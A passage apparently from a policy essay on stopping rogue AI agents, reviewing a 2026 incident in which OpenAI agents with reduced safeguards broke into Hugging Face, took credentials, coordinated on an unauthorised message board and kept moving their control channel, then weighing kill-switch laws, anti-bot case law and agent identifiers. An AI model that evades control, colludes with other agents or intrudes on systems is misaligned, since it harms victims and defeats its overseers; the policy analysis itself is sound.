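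Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that the intruding agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. The company didn't know who had sent the agents, which worked from many short-lived computing environments and kept moving the channel that controlled them. It also couldn't tell which model they ran on, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

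On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own and that it had reduced their safeguards for a test. Later investigations, which Perez summarises, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that 700 had joined the attack. Perez adds the board to his list as a seventh place where someone might have stopped the agents.

Hugging Face had only shut the agents out of its own systems. If they had moved on to another company, that company would have had to notice them itself, and few potential victims have a security team that has its own AI agents.

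The AI Kill Switch Act might not have helped. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured when the agents reached the open internet. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to incidents that harm nobody outside the company doing the test.

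### Blocking automated visitors

Companies have tried for decades to keep automated programs off their websites, and American courts have supported them unevenly. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a program was copying eBay's auction listings. The company had used a standard notice to exclude the program and had blocked its internet addresses, but neither measure worked. The court granted a preliminary order against the copying on the theory that it trespassed on eBay's computers.

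Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court limited that theory. A former employee had been sending critical emails to Intel's staff. The court held that this kind of trespass doesn't cover a message that neither damages a computer nor impairs its working. The forty unwanted emails Sebo received in a week would be hard to call a trespass, so he might need to rely on other legal claims. A trespass claim would be stronger against the researcher who crashed an agent owner's mail server with large attachments.

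In the third case, LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company whose bots collected data from members' public profiles, and hiQ at first won a court order against the block. After more than five years of litigation, a court upheld the ban on such collection in LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent order to stop. Perez stresses that LinkedIn won through its contract and a settlement, and that no court recognised a general right to exclude.

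A website's owner can ask visitors to accept terms of use, but an email recipient or a pedestrian can't. They can still block or avoid an agent, though these cases give them little to rely on in court when blocking fails.

People who want an agent to stop contacting them might do better with a law that requires someone else to act on their request. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives this right to people whose intimate pictures appear online without their consent. They can apply to the platform without getting a court order or finding out who posted the picture. The platform must then remove it within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A company that hosts agents could have a similar duty to stop an agent from contacting anyone who asks. A false request would do little damage, because it would end only the agent's contact with the person who made it.

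### Finding the owner

Blocking the agent doesn't help somebody who wants an apology, a correction or compensation, which must come from the agent's owner. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown* (2011), England's High Court ordered unidentified people to stop spreading a woman's private pictures. So a victim doesn't always need to know who the wrongdoers are to go to court, but she does need money and time, and the order achieves little until somebody finds the people it binds.

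An identifier could make this easier. Perez cites two papers by Alan Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). The second discusses separate channels for agents, which a service could shut down without cutting off its human users.

For the stranger, an identifier might work like a car's number plate. Each message would carry a number, and a register would link that number to the company hosting the agent. The recipient would complain to the company, which would pass the complaint to the owner without having to publish the owner's name. Pike's readers could then have traced his letter to Sage and might not have blamed Anthropic. The number would need a digital signature that others can't copy, because otherwise an impostor could use someone else's number, just as they can use someone else's display name.

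Identifiers would work best for agents whose owners have nothing to hide, like most of those on iLands. An agent that breaks into other people's computers is unlikely to identify itself. A register might still have helped Hugging Face indirectly if the public services the agents passed through had blocked unidentified agents, but that rule would also shut out harmless programs whose owners hadn't registered.

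### What Perez's reforms would give a bystander

Perez would require whoever controls each of the six places to keep a working way to halt the agent there. In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud companies and others to interrupt a specified activity. The agency would give reasons for each order and state the conditions for a restart. The order would expire after a short time unless the agency showed it was still needed.

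These reforms would make it more likely that an official or a company could stop a dangerous agent, but a bystander would have to persuade one of them to act.

His proposals on evidence have the same limit, which is surprising because he criticises existing AI laws for ignoring what bystanders know. He suggests that when a deployer supplies credible evidence of danger, the European authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. A neighbour who supplied the same evidence would have only the right to complain. The EU could extend the duty to credible complaints under Article 85, and the authority could answer many similar complaints in a single decision.

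The manual stop on physical equipment is the only proposal that gives a bystander direct control. If a child in the kitchen should be able to turn off the oven, the same reasoning implies that every delivery robot should have a stop button. Perez acknowledges that a manual stop works only against dangers that someone present can interrupt.

Other proposals would protect people who have no power to stop an AI system themselves. They would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is down, enough to treat the most urgent patients or keep the water running. Any stop, justified or not, would then do less harm, so officials would have less reason to hesitate. The proposals would also give everyone the right to keep usable copies of their essential medical and financial records somewhere no agent can reach. If an agent altered a patient's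 records before anyone stopped it, the patient could then show the hospital what they used to contain.
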